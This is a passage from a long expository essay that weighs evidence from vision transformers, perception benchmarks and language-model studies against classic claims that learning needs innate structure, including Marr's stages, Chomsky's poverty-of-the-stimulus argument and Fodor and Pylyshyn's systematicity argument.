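Convolution did not settle whether a network needs some cortex-like structure to start learning from. Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat had given a general reason to think it does in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). A learner with few built-in assumptions can fit almost anything, so it needs an enormous number of examples to generalize correctly. They concluded that the networks of the time were largely inadequate for hard problems of perception, and that the important properties would have to be built in.

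In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested the vision transformer, a network with much less built in. It cuts the image into 196 square patches, turns each into a list of numbers, and adds a learned code for the patch's position. Each layer computes how relevant every patch is to every other, then updates each patch's numbers with a mixture of information from the others, weighted by relevance. Information can pass between opposite corners of the image as easily as between neighbouring patches. Apart from the division into patches, almost nothing in the design reflects that images are two-dimensional.

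Vision transformers trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. They were about level when trained on 14 million images and slightly ahead with 300 million, getting 88.6% correct on ImageNet against 87.5%. Geman and colleagues were therefore right that such a learner needs a great deal of data, but wrong to infer that the structure had to be built in. The transformers learned some of it in training. Their position codes came to reflect the layout of the grid of image patches, and parts of their early layers attended mostly to nearby patches, much as convolutional filters do. DeepMind researchers reported in 2023 that convolutional networks trained with similar resources performed about as well as vision transformers, so building in convolution did no harm either.

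Three-dimensional descriptions can also arise in training. For *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024), Mohamed El Banani and colleagues trained small programs to read depth and surface direction from the internal numbers of existing vision networks. This worked well for several networks, but the networks were poor at matching the same point on an object across two very different views. They seem to have learned something like Marr's middle stage, which describes surfaces as seen from one place, but not his final one.

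### Texture and shape

Good recognition can also rest on cues that people hardly use. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Robert Geirhos, Claudio Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People call this a cat, but a standard convolutional network gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and none of its top three answers was a cat. Across many such pictures, people went by shape about 96% of the time and the network about 22%. Biederman had treated texture as an inefficient way to recognize objects, but it works in ordinary photographs, so the network relied on it.

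The network's architecture did not cause its reliance on texture. Geirhos and colleagues trained the same network on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of various artworks, which made texture useless as a clue. The network then went by shape 81% of the time. A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters later reached 87% without training on repainted pictures.

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues used findings of this sort to argue against the claim that such networks are the best models of human vision. That claim rested mostly on how well the networks predict people's errors and brain activity. They replied that a network can predict both while relying on quite different features from the ones people use, if the two kinds of features happen to occur together in the test images. They added that networks fail to reproduce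 most of what psychologists have found in controlled experiments. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) answered that the networks change quickly and that many of their current failures will not last. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) accepted much of the criticism and proposed changing the training data and learning algorithms.

If Bowers and colleagues are right, the networks recognise objects without the human mechanism, which further weakens the claims that recognition requires it. All three claims failed for the task of naming the object in a photograph. No one had to build in solid parts, the systems learned from still pictures without moving, and the cortex's local wiring turned out to be optional. A looser version of the cortex claim held, since every successful system learned several layers of features from examples.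 This excludes the single-layer perceptron and the hand-designed features that lost in 2012.

### Reliable perception

Naming objects in ordinary photographs is only part of seeing. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify almost any image. An attacker calculates how each input number affects the score for the right answer, then changes every number slightly in the direction that lowers that score. These small changes can add up to a large effect. For a single unit with 150,528 inputs and weights of about 0.01, changing each input by 0.007 shifts the total by 150,528 × 0.007 × 0.01, or about 10.5. In a well-known example from 2014, changing each input by 0.007 switched a network's label for an image from "panda" (58% confidence) to "gibbon" (99%).

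Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that images altered to fool neural networks also influence people who see them for less than a tenth of a second. People do much better when they have time to look. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) estimated that people would get about 90% right on a standard set of small images altered in this way, compared with 74% for the best network then available.

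Current models make mistakes even without adversarial attacks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but only 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with visual perception than with text. The 73% is a share of the errors, not an error rate, and the exam included only questions that at least one model had failed during development.

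Other tests from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 failures by 24 models on questions about what is going on in a scene, and attributed 53% to visual perception and 5% to abstract reasoning. In one example from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), three leading models answered on every attempt that two more white books would not fit on a library shelf, although it had gaps for them. Models are particularly weak at counting. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed 62% of the counting questions on each of three runs, before the benchmark included the stronger GPT-6 Astra.

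Zhang and colleagues tested the claim about active looking most directly. They used 85 images with tasks that can't be done in one glance, such as following a rope through a tangle or counting the separate patches of grass in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%. In three tasks that required listing what lies along a path, no model got a single path right. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum added only eight percentage points and multiplied the cost nearly a hundredfold. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the exact gap is probably out of date.

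These models take in the image once, as a fixed set of patches, though they can shift attention among the patches as they reason. When Zhang and colleagues let Claude Fable 5 write programs to crop, enlarge and measure parts of the image, its score rose from 3.5% to 50.6%. That fits a weaker form of the claim, in which careful perception requires going back to the image but not a body or moving eyes. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because the programs also took measurements that people make by eye. Many of the remaining errors came from programs that misread a shadow or a texture, which a glance at the result should have revealed. More inspection does not always help either. On the scientific images in Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), where the best score was 64%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol and did about equally well.

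The models already score higher than people on some spatial questions. *FlowBench* (2026) includes questions about which objects are closest to one another and how many lie within a given distance, in some cases after a movement. GPT-6 Astra got 94% of the comparisons and 86% of the distance questions right, against 87% and 71% for people, although the model and the people answered different subsets. The model had no three-dimensional input and no special module for geometry. Marr's final stage therefore looks unnecessary for many spatial judgements, as well as for naming objects.

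It is less clear whether larger models will fix the rest. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fitted curves to the errors of five series of models and extended them to unlimited model size and image detail. The predicted error fell to almost zero in 72% of the fits for perception, but in 20% of them at least a fifth of the answers stayed wrong. Such long extrapolations are weak evidence either way. The necessity claims about robust perception remain undecided because no system yet sees as dependably as people do. The claim about active looking has the best chance of surviving, in its weaker form, which doesn't require a body. Even that form would be refuted by a model that reliably traced ropes and counted patches after taking in the image once.

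## Grammar and innate rules

Vision transformers needed millions of photographs to do well, but children learn the grammar of their language from far fewer examples, and nobody teaches them most of its rules. Since the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that the speech children hear cannot account for what they come to know, so part of that knowledge must be innate. He calls this part Universal Grammar.

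Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set it out in roughly these steps:

1. A child has to find the correct rule among many possible ones.
2. The speech the child hears is limited and sometimes misleading, and most of the wrong rules fit it too.
3. Children reliably arrive at the correct rule all the same.
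4. It is not obvious how a learner with only general-purpose methods could do this.
5. So children must have innate biases that are specific to language.

Chomsky's argument, like Bar-Hillel's, goes from saying that no alternative is known (step 4) to saying that none is possible (step 5). His conclusion was about children, but step 4 applies to any general-purpose learner, so researchers can test it with a machine, provided the machine gets no more to learn from than a child does.

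The standard example is how English speakers form yes/no questions. "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?" A child might conclude that the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb (a word such as "will", "can" or "is") to the front. A sentence with two auxiliaries shows why that is wrong. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, uses "The dog that will chase the cat will bark":

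- Moving the first "will" gives "Will the dog that chase the cat will bark?", which no English speaker would say.
- Moving the second gives "Will the dog that will chase the cat bark?", which is correct.

Always moving the last auxiliary fails too. To turn "The dog in the corner will chase the dog that will bark" into a question, speakers have to move the first "will". They move the main clause's auxiliary, wherever it comes in the sentence. The rule therefore depends on how words group into phrases and clauses, not on counting from either end.

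Sentences with a single auxiliary fit both the correct rule and the first-auxiliary rule. Julie Legate and Charles Yang estimated in 2002 that the questions that distinguish the two rules make up fewer than one in 1,000 of the sentences adults say to children. Yet when Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama prompted children to ask such questions in 1987, the younger group (up to about four and a half) got 38% right and the older group (up to almost six) got 80%. The children often made other mistakes, such as saying an auxiliary twice, but none made the mistake that the first-auxiliary rule predicts.

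The evidence is rare, but it may not be absent. If one sentence in 2,000 is a question of this kind, a child who hears two million sentences would hear a thousand of them. The argument also depends on other sentences containing no useful hints, and until recently nobody had a good way to check that.

### What Gold's theorem proves

A theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967 seemed to give the argument mathematical support. Gold imagined a learner that hears an endless series of sentences from one language. Every grammatical sentence eventually appears, and ungrammatical ones never do. After each sentence the learner guesses which language it is, and it succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right one for good. Gold proved that no learner can succeed with every language in a collection that includes all finite languages and at least one infinite language.

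A toy case shows why. Suppose that the only word is "ha". Language 1 contains just "ha", language 2 contains "ha" and "ha ha", language 3 adds "ha ha ha", and so on. One further language, the infinite one, contains every string of "ha"s. Now suppose that a learner succeeds with all the finite languages, and that a speaker wants to defeat it:

1. The speaker repeats "ha" until the learner guesses language 1. It has to do so eventually, because otherwise it would fail with language 1.
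2. The speaker then says "ha ha" until the learner guesses language 2, then "ha ha ha" until it guesses language 3, and carries on like this forever.
3. Every string of "ha"s turns up along the way, so the speaker is reciting the infinite language. But the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on that language.

Conversely, if a learner guesses the infinite language early and the true language is finite, no sentence it hears will ever show that the guess is wrong.

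Like the bound on sorting, Gold's theorem holds only under its assumptions. The learner gets no corrections, must identify the language exactly, and must succeed with any order of sentences, including one chosen to mislead it, which is not how parents talk to children. Gold himself showed that changing the assumptions changes the result. Kodner, Payne and Heinz point out in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that he proved all computable languages can be learned from grammatical sentences alone if a certain kind of computable process generates the sequence.

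Kodner and colleagues still think that the mathematics of learning favours Chomsky. They argue that no learner can master every computable language with limited data and time, so a fast learner has to start with a restricted set of possibilities. That is right, but the restriction could be any inductive bias, meaning any tendency to prefer some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well. They suggest that such biases are "some form of the Universal Grammar". On that reading, even a general tendency to connect things that occur close together would count as Universal Grammar, and the claim that learners need Universal Grammar would no longer rule out any learner that works.

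### Training networks on a child's share of words

Kodner and colleagues were replying to the psychologist Steven Piantadosi, who wrote in 2023 that "modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language". He argued that these models acquire grammar even though their design is "relatively unconstrained", and that methods for training them on small amounts of text would inevitably improve. Kodner and colleagues objected that the networks do have biases, which researchers understand poorly, and that they learn from far more language than a human could. Children hear at most about ten million words a year. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on 300 billion words and word pieces, which a child would need roughly 30,000 years to hear at that rate.

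The BabyLM challenge, which also began in 2023, invites researchers to close this gap by training models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compared the results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*. The usual test gives a model pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and counts how often it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. On a broad set of such pairs, the best model they reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, compared with about 90% for individual people. Some models went through their training text ten times, whereas children hear each sentence once.

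Most of those pairs test ordinary grammar that children encounter all the time. Yang and colleagues built a test called POSH-BENCH specifically for the cases that feature in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. It has 4,500 pairs on four phenomena:

- **Questions:** "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" is correct, and "Did the man who the boy see will leave?" is not.
- **Islands**, phrases that a question word cannot be moved out of: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
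- **Binding**, or what words like "herself" can refer to: "The boy said the girl likes herself" is correct, but "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not.
- **"Wanna":** people say "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?", although "Who do you want to laugh?" is fine.

The training sets contained 10, 30, 50 or 100 million words. The first three span estimates of how many words children hear by the age of five, and about three quarters of their text was transcribed speech. In one version of these three sets, Yang and colleagues removed every sentence they classed as direct evidence for the right rule, so a model could learn it only from indirect evidence in the remaining sentences. They trained transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. For comparison, they used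 a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, based on counts of word sequences in its training text.

The transformers did better than chance on all four phenomena after only 10 million words without direct evidence:

| | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million words | Transformer, 100 million words | Children |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Islands | 68% | 72% | 82% | 78–93% at four to five, depending on the type |
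| Questions | 56% | 54% | 52% | 80% at about five |
| Binding | 53% | 65% | 73% | 89% at six |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 85% | 92% | no comparable figure |

Guessing would score 50%. The models in the last transformer column had some direct evidence. The children did a different task, producing sentences or acting them out, so the table is better for comparing rates of progress than scores. Children improve quickly on questions between the ages of three and six, while the transformers made no progress.

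An above-chance score is also weaker evidence of a structural rule than it seems. Trained on 10 million words, the 5-gram model got 61% of the question pairs right, more than the transformer, although it cannot represent a main clause. It also matched the transformer on "wanna". Hao (2025) argues in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* that the wrong question is a tempting mistake for a learner that forms questions by moving words, but a language model doesn't move words and may favour the right question simply because it looks more like ordinary text. The binding results are better evidence of a structural rule, because the 5-gram model stayed below chance however much text it had, while the transformer improved steadily.

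Putting the direct evidence back into the training text made no consistent difference. Yang and colleagues then tried three ways of giving the transformers a head start, using the 10-million-word set. They trained some first on strings of nested brackets to accustom them to hierarchical structure. They steered the attention of others to follow each sentence's grammatical structure. A third group began with a strong preference for recent words, which faded during training, much as a child's limited memory grows. Steering by grammatical structure helped most on broad grammar tests. On POSH-BENCH, the gains were smaller and uneven. Steering helped with questions and binding, while brackets combined with the fading preference helped with islands. These results come from particular implementations of each idea, so they don't show that innate grammar would be useless to a child.

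Networks did less well in other studies. *Mind the Gap* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that small models trained on child-oriented text only partly learned how question words relate to the gaps they leave, and often violated island constraints. Yang and colleagues found that models scored lower on islands in three other tests than on POSH-BENCH, so the high POSH-BENCH scores may partly reflect its choice of words and sentence templates.

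In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir use neural networks to gauge what the evidence supports, which linguists had found very hard to assess. They looked at sentences in which one question word fills two gaps, such as "Which report did you file without reading?" According to Bazin and colleagues, networks trained on about 10 million words of conversations with children scored barely above chance on such sentences. A network's failure shows only that the evidence was insufficient for that network, whereas success would show that the evidence was sufficient.

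### From learning too little to learning too much

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not learn language in principle, because their representations lacked structure. Now that networks write fluent prose, Chomsky has raised a seemingly opposite objection. He told an interviewer that a language model "does exactly as well with impossible systems as with languages", and therefore reveals nothing about language. Linguists call a language impossible if no child could acquire it in the normal way, for instance because its rules depend on counting words.

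Strohmaier, in *LLMs and Human Cognition*, was at first surprised by this reversal but came to see the same assumptions behind both objections. Chomsky holds that people learn and use language by testing hypotheses against limited evidence, guided by innate abilities, and that statistical learning is a different process, so his position is consistent. But the newer objection gives up the claim that innate biases are necessary. If models learn English without the biases that keep children away from counting rules, a learner can master English without them. The remaining dispute is about whether the models explain human learning.

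Chomsky's claim about impossible languages is also testable. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained copies of GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019, on English text and on systematically altered versions of it. They shuffled the words of each sentence in some versions and reversed them in others. In another, they replaced the ending of each present-tense verb with a separate marker four words later, so "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". The models learned to predict unaltered or nearly unaltered English more efficiently than the other versions, and they had the most trouble with random shuffles.

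Hunter objects that the marker test compares the wrong pair of languages. In the control language the marker came right after the verb, so the altered language differed both in requiring counting and in separating the marker from its verb. Linguists claim that human languages connect distant words by structure and never by counting. A test of this claim would compare the four-word rule with a structural rule that also puts the marker at a distance, such as after the verb's object. The counting rule would give "He clean the bookshelf with glee S" and the structural rule would give "He clean the bookshelf S with glee".

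Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the approach with nine languages and six alterations. The real language was easier for GPT-2 in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. When they swapped the first and third words of every sentence, the altered version was easier in seven of the nine languages. They also split up the text differently from the earlier study and changed some training settings, and they acknowledge that these choices could have changed the results. If a human-like bias appears or vanishes with such choices, it is weak, at least in GPT-2.

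Bowers and Mitchell argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that even the original results support Chomsky. The hardest languages had random word order, or a different arbitrary order for each sentence length, and any learner would struggle with those. Several others were almost as easy as English. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who worked on the original study, reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that every altered language was harder to learn than English. They add that it isn't clear that people find impossible languages harder to learn. In a 2003 experiment, adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Chomsky's supporters can answer that those adults were solving a puzzle rather than acquiring a language, and that brain scans showed a difference between the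 two. If so, ease of learning alone cannot show which languages are impossible for humans.

### Two fallacies and the linguists' replies

Futrell and Mahowald were defending a 2025 article in which they argued that language models should change linguistic theory but do not replace it. The article drew 25 commentaries, and they think two mistakes recur in many of the hostile ones.

Futrell and Mahowald call the first mistake the String Statistics Strawman. The mistake is inferring that language models cannot capture grammar because they learn from word sequences. Chomsky showed in 1957 that simple statistics of word sequences cannot capture grammar. His example was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical although nobody had ever said it. He had in mind systems like the 5-gram model. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system trained on sequences need not be limited to representing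 sequences, just as children learn from sounds but can represent more than sounds. Hao notes that most language models assign Chomsky's sentence a higher probability than the same words in reverse.

The second is the As Good As It Gets Assumption, which treats the current limits of language models, or of research on them, as permanent. Futrell and Mahowald give an example from 1988, when Steven Pinker and Alan Prince attacked an early network that learned English past tenses. Much of their criticism concerned the network's odd way of encoding sounds. That criticism was correct, but later networks dropped the encoding. The warning against this assumption is fair, but it isn't evidence that the present gap between models and children will close.

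Several generative linguists, who work in Chomsky's tradition, were unpersuaded. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues called language models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and need vast amounts of data, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures by recursion. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz dismissed the article's moderate tone as an illusion. Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, agrees with his fellow linguists that the success of language models does not refute their approach, but he wants the field to adopt the tools of computational research. He suggests treating a network's architecture as a hypothesis about what a learner starts with, and has tested this by building a grammatical operation into a small model, which barely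 reached the baseline on a standard grammar test.

In *Not-So-Strange Love*, McCoy (2026) argues that language models and generative theories are compatible. He and his colleagues trained a network on many artificial languages that follow a generative theory of syllables, adjusting it until it could learn new ones of the same kind quickly. It then needed 100 examples to learn a language's syllable patterns, compared with 20,000 for a standard network. It could also learn languages that are impossible under the theory, but only with far more data. The experiment shows how much the right bias can reduce the data a network needs. However, syllables are much simpler than sentences, and Bowers and Mitchell say that a later attempt with syntax did not make models much more efficient.

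McCoy also suggests that ordinary language models may have picked up formal structures of this kind on their own. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions*. They altered the internal workings of language models and found that the models handle questions, relative clauses and related constructions in similar, abstract ways, much as linguistic theories would predict. Futrell and Mahowald would regard finding full generative machinery inside a model as a striking victory for Chomsky's tradition. Such a finding would support his description of grammar, but not the claim that grammar has to be innate, because the model would have learned it.

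The claim that any competent speaker must have an innate grammar has failed. GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every part of POSH-BENCH without being given a Universal Grammar. It is still true that a learner needs some bias towards the kinds of patterns that languages contain, and that counting short word sequences is not enough. But this bias can be general and a matter of degree, which is a much weaker claim than Chomsky's.

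His original question of how children manage with so little remains open. Bazin and colleagues conclude that experiments with small models have neither refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument nor shown that learning without innate grammar is impossible. The clearest gap is in the question pairs, where no model that Yang and colleagues trained on 100 million words or fewer, without added biases, got more than 61% right.

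## Structured thought and symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack on neural networks was mainly about thought, and grammar was one example of the structure they believed thinking needs. Fodor had argued since 1975 that people think in a mental language, often called Mentalese, with its own words and grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that, in this view, someone who believes that whales are mammals has a mental sentence that combines a symbol for whales with a symbol for mammals. From this and the mental sentence that Moby Dick is a whale, the person can derive the mental sentence that Moby Dick is a mammal.

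Fodor called this hypothesis the only game in town. The leading theories of perception, decision-making and language comprehension in the 1970s all described the mind as computing with internal representations, and he thought that anyone who accepts a theory should accept what it postulates. The hypothesis also explained how a physical object could reason. A machine can get from "P and Q" to "P" by deleting everything from the "and" onwards. It doesn't need to understand P, and if the first sentence is true, so is the second. With enough rules of this kind, a device that responds only to the shapes of symbols can draw sound conclusions, and Fodor knew of no rival hypothesis that explained this.

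An argument that relies on a theory having no rivals holds only until a rival appears. Connectionism, which models the mind as a neural network with no stored sentences or explicit rules, became one in the 1980s.

### The dilemma for neural networks

Fodor and Pylyshyn replied in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In general, the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others built from the same parts. They called this systematicity.
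2. Symbols with parts explain it. Both thoughts consist of the same three symbols in a different order, and the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement, a property known as compositionality.
3. Nothing about neural networks as such explains it. An engineer could wire one that represents "John loves Mary" and has no way to represent "Mary loves John".
4. So a network either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a language of thought. If it implements one, it describes how the brain carries out symbolic thinking, much as a circuit diagram describes how a computer runs a program, and is no alternative to Fodor's theory.

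The third step proves less than it seems to. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that building one systematic network is not enough, because a theory must show why thought has to be systematic. But symbols do not guarantee systematicity either, as the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out. A programmer could write a mental grammar in which "John" can only be the subject. Both theories therefore need a further assumption about how the system came to be organised as it is. For a network, that assumption could concern its training.

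The fourth step relies on a sharp distinction between rejecting symbols and implementing them. Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had often tried to give networks structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky made the most developed attempt, showing how a list of numbers can represent a structured thought.

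Suppose that a network represents John by the numbers (1, 2) and Mary by (3, 1). Adding the two lists gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom, so addition alone loses the structure. Smolensky's solution was to give the roles numbers as well, say (1, 1) for the lover and (1, −1) for the loved one, and to multiply every number for a person by every number for that person's role:

| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
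|---|---|---|
| Lover | John: (1, 1, 2, 2) | Mary: (3, 3, 1, 1) |
| Loved one | Mary: (3, −3, 1, −1) | John: (1, −1, 2, −2) |
| Sum | (4, −2, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The sums now differ, and a simple calculation shows who has which role. In the first sum, the first two numbers average 1 and the last two average 2, so the lover is (1, 2), or John. Smolensky called this a tensor product representation.

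Fodor and McLaughlin replied that John is not really a part of this representation. In a Mentalese sentence, the symbol for John is present whenever the sentence is, and it can have effects. In the sum (4, −2, 3, 1), every number mixes John with Mary. They argued that a component that can only be calculated, and is not present as a separate piece, cannot have effects. Smolensky maintained that networks of this kind approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them, which would put them between the two options that Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several networks proposed as answers to the 1988 challenge, including Smolensky's, and says it was generally unclear whether they met it.

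### Teaching networks to recombine

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned the challenge into a measurable test in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). They built a set of 20,910 commands, such as "walk left" and "run twice", each paired with the correct sequence of actions. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. In the hardest test, the training examples paired "run" with RUN and "run twice" with RUN RUN, and included many other combinations of known verbs, but "jump" appeared only by itself, paired with JUMP. The network then had to carry out "jump twice". Anyone who knows what "jump" and "run twice" mean can work out that the answer is JUMP JUMP.

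Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the networks. The best version in each test got these results:

| What was new in the test | Correct |
|---|---:|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", learned only by itself | 90.3% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "jump", learned only by itself | 1.2% |

"Turn left" was easier because the same action also occurs in commands like "walk left", so the networks had been trained on it in many contexts. They still made strange errors with it. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

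The network apparently failed on "jump" because it had not learned that "jump" is the same sort of word as "run", "look" and "walk". It represented those three words similarly, but its representation of "jump" was close to nothing else. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that a single isolated example may give a machine too little evidence that "jump" belongs with the others, so they added some combinations containing "jump" to the training set. With eight of them, the best network got 38% of the remaining combinations right, and with 32 it got 88%. The networks generalized, but gradually and from many examples, whereas a person who has grasped a rule can apply it to a new word at once.

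This was good evidence for Fodor and Pylyshyn's view of networks trained in the ordinary way. But the training had never rewarded a network for using a newly introduced word in new combinations. Lake and Baroni (2023) changed that in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* by training a standard transformer on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own invented words and rules. In each task the network was given a few examples and had to answer new questions, so it could do well only by learning how to pick up rules, an approach called meta-learning.

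They then gave the network and 25 people a task with rules that had not appeared in training. "Wif", "dax" and "lug" stood for a green, a red and a blue circle. "Wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green, and "dax kiki lug" meant blue, red, because "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it. The correct answer to "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is therefore blue, green, red, green. People answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%.

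The closeness of those two figures is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni added typical human mistakes to the training answers at about the rate people made them. The network's best run is more informative, since it got every item right when it always gave its most probable answer. A version of the method also cut the error rate on the "jump" test from 99% to 0.2%. However, the network was systematic only in the ways it had been trained to be. It got nothing right when the test required longer action sequences than the training set, or when a related benchmark used new sentence structures.

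These results refute the claim that a network needs built-in symbols to recombine learned elements as people do. Lake and Baroni did not investigate whether the network had learned to use symbols of its own.

### Symbol-like mechanisms in language models

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the inner workings of Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta. They gave it puzzles made of arbitrary words, such as "cup moon cup, lamp frog lamp, tree shoe ...", where the rule is ABA and the answer is "tree". Other puzzles followed the rule ABB. Llama got 95% of the puzzles right. Gary Marcus and colleagues had reported in 1999 that seven-month-old infants can tell such patterns apart, and researchers have used the task to argue that people process symbols, since the words give no clue to the answer.

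The work is done by attention heads, the components of a transformer that pass information from one position in the text to another. Yang and colleagues identified three kinds:

1. In the early layers, some heads register that the third word in "cup moon cup" repeats the first, and mark it as an A, largely regardless of which word it is.
2. In the middle layers, other heads use the completed examples to predict that the next item will also be an A.
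3. In the later layers, a third group looks up which word is the A in the unfinished example and outputs "tree".

To check that these heads do what they appear to do, Yang and colleagues compared pairs of puzzles like "cup moon cup" and "moon cup cup". Both end in "cup", but "cup" is an A in the first and a B in the second. When they copied the output of the early heads from one puzzle into the other, the model's preference shifted towards the answer the other rule would give. Disabling the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Disabling other heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all of them were disabled.

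McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested Smolensky's idea directly in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). They fitted tensor products to the internal numbers of seven language models, and the fit was close. They then edited those numbers in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. For the input "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the component for "polite" as a description of the object and added one for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model continued as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". This method worked about 90% of the time across 31 kinds of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and language.

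That is a fairly direct answer to Fodor and McLaughlin. The edit changes every number in the representation slightly, so the word "polite" is not a separate piece of it, yet changing that component alone has the same effect as moving a symbol. The result also makes it less plausible that the model stores every combination as a unit. McCoy and colleagues fitted their equations without certain combinations, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence, and for most tasks the equations still predicted well how the model represents those combinations.

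### Why both sides claim the result

Yang and colleagues point out that their finding supports two opposing camps. Nobody built these operations into Llama, which counts against the view, associated with Marcus, that a network needs innate symbolic machinery to reason abstractly. But the model seems to do the task through something very like symbol processing, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma would lead one to expect. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that any systematic mind must have symbols, and a mind that learned its symbols would meet that requirement.

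In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) use Marr's levels to argue that symbols and networks explain different things. Symbolic systems such as grammar and logic describe the problem that people and language models both have to solve, while networks may better describe how they solve it. They argue that the networks' success does not show that symbols can be left out of the explanation, because the networks learned from text, code and mathematics, all of which symbolic systems generate. They conclude that behaviour once taken as evidence for symbols in the mind, such as combining familiar ideas in new ways, can no longer settle whether the mind uses them, because networks show the same behaviour.

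A system can behave as if it followed a rule that appears nowhere inside it. Dennett made this point against Fodor in the 1970s with the example of a chess program. The designer of a rival program said of it that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". This description helped predict the program's moves, but no part of the program represented that thought. Fodor could accept the example because he allowed that a system may follow some rules without representing them, but he held that the things the rules operate on must be represented.

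An experiment on the network's internal states can test whether it implements a variable or has merely learned which words tend to go where. In the first case, some internal state should stand for "A" whatever word is in that position. Changing only that state should produce the answer the rules then require, for every word, including words that never had that role in training. In the second case, no such state exists, and the network should fail when familiar words change places.

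In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks only on the ABA and ABB puzzles. In one training set any word could be an A or a B, and in another each word always had the same role. Networks trained on either set got almost every ordinary test item right, but the two groups used different mechanisms. When Li and Webb swapped the internal state for A with the one for B, the answer switched to the other rule 98% of the time in networks trained with flexible roles and almost never in those trained with fixed ones. When they reversed the words' usual roles, networks that had learned fixed roles from a vocabulary of only 100 words failed, but those with larger vocabularies did not.

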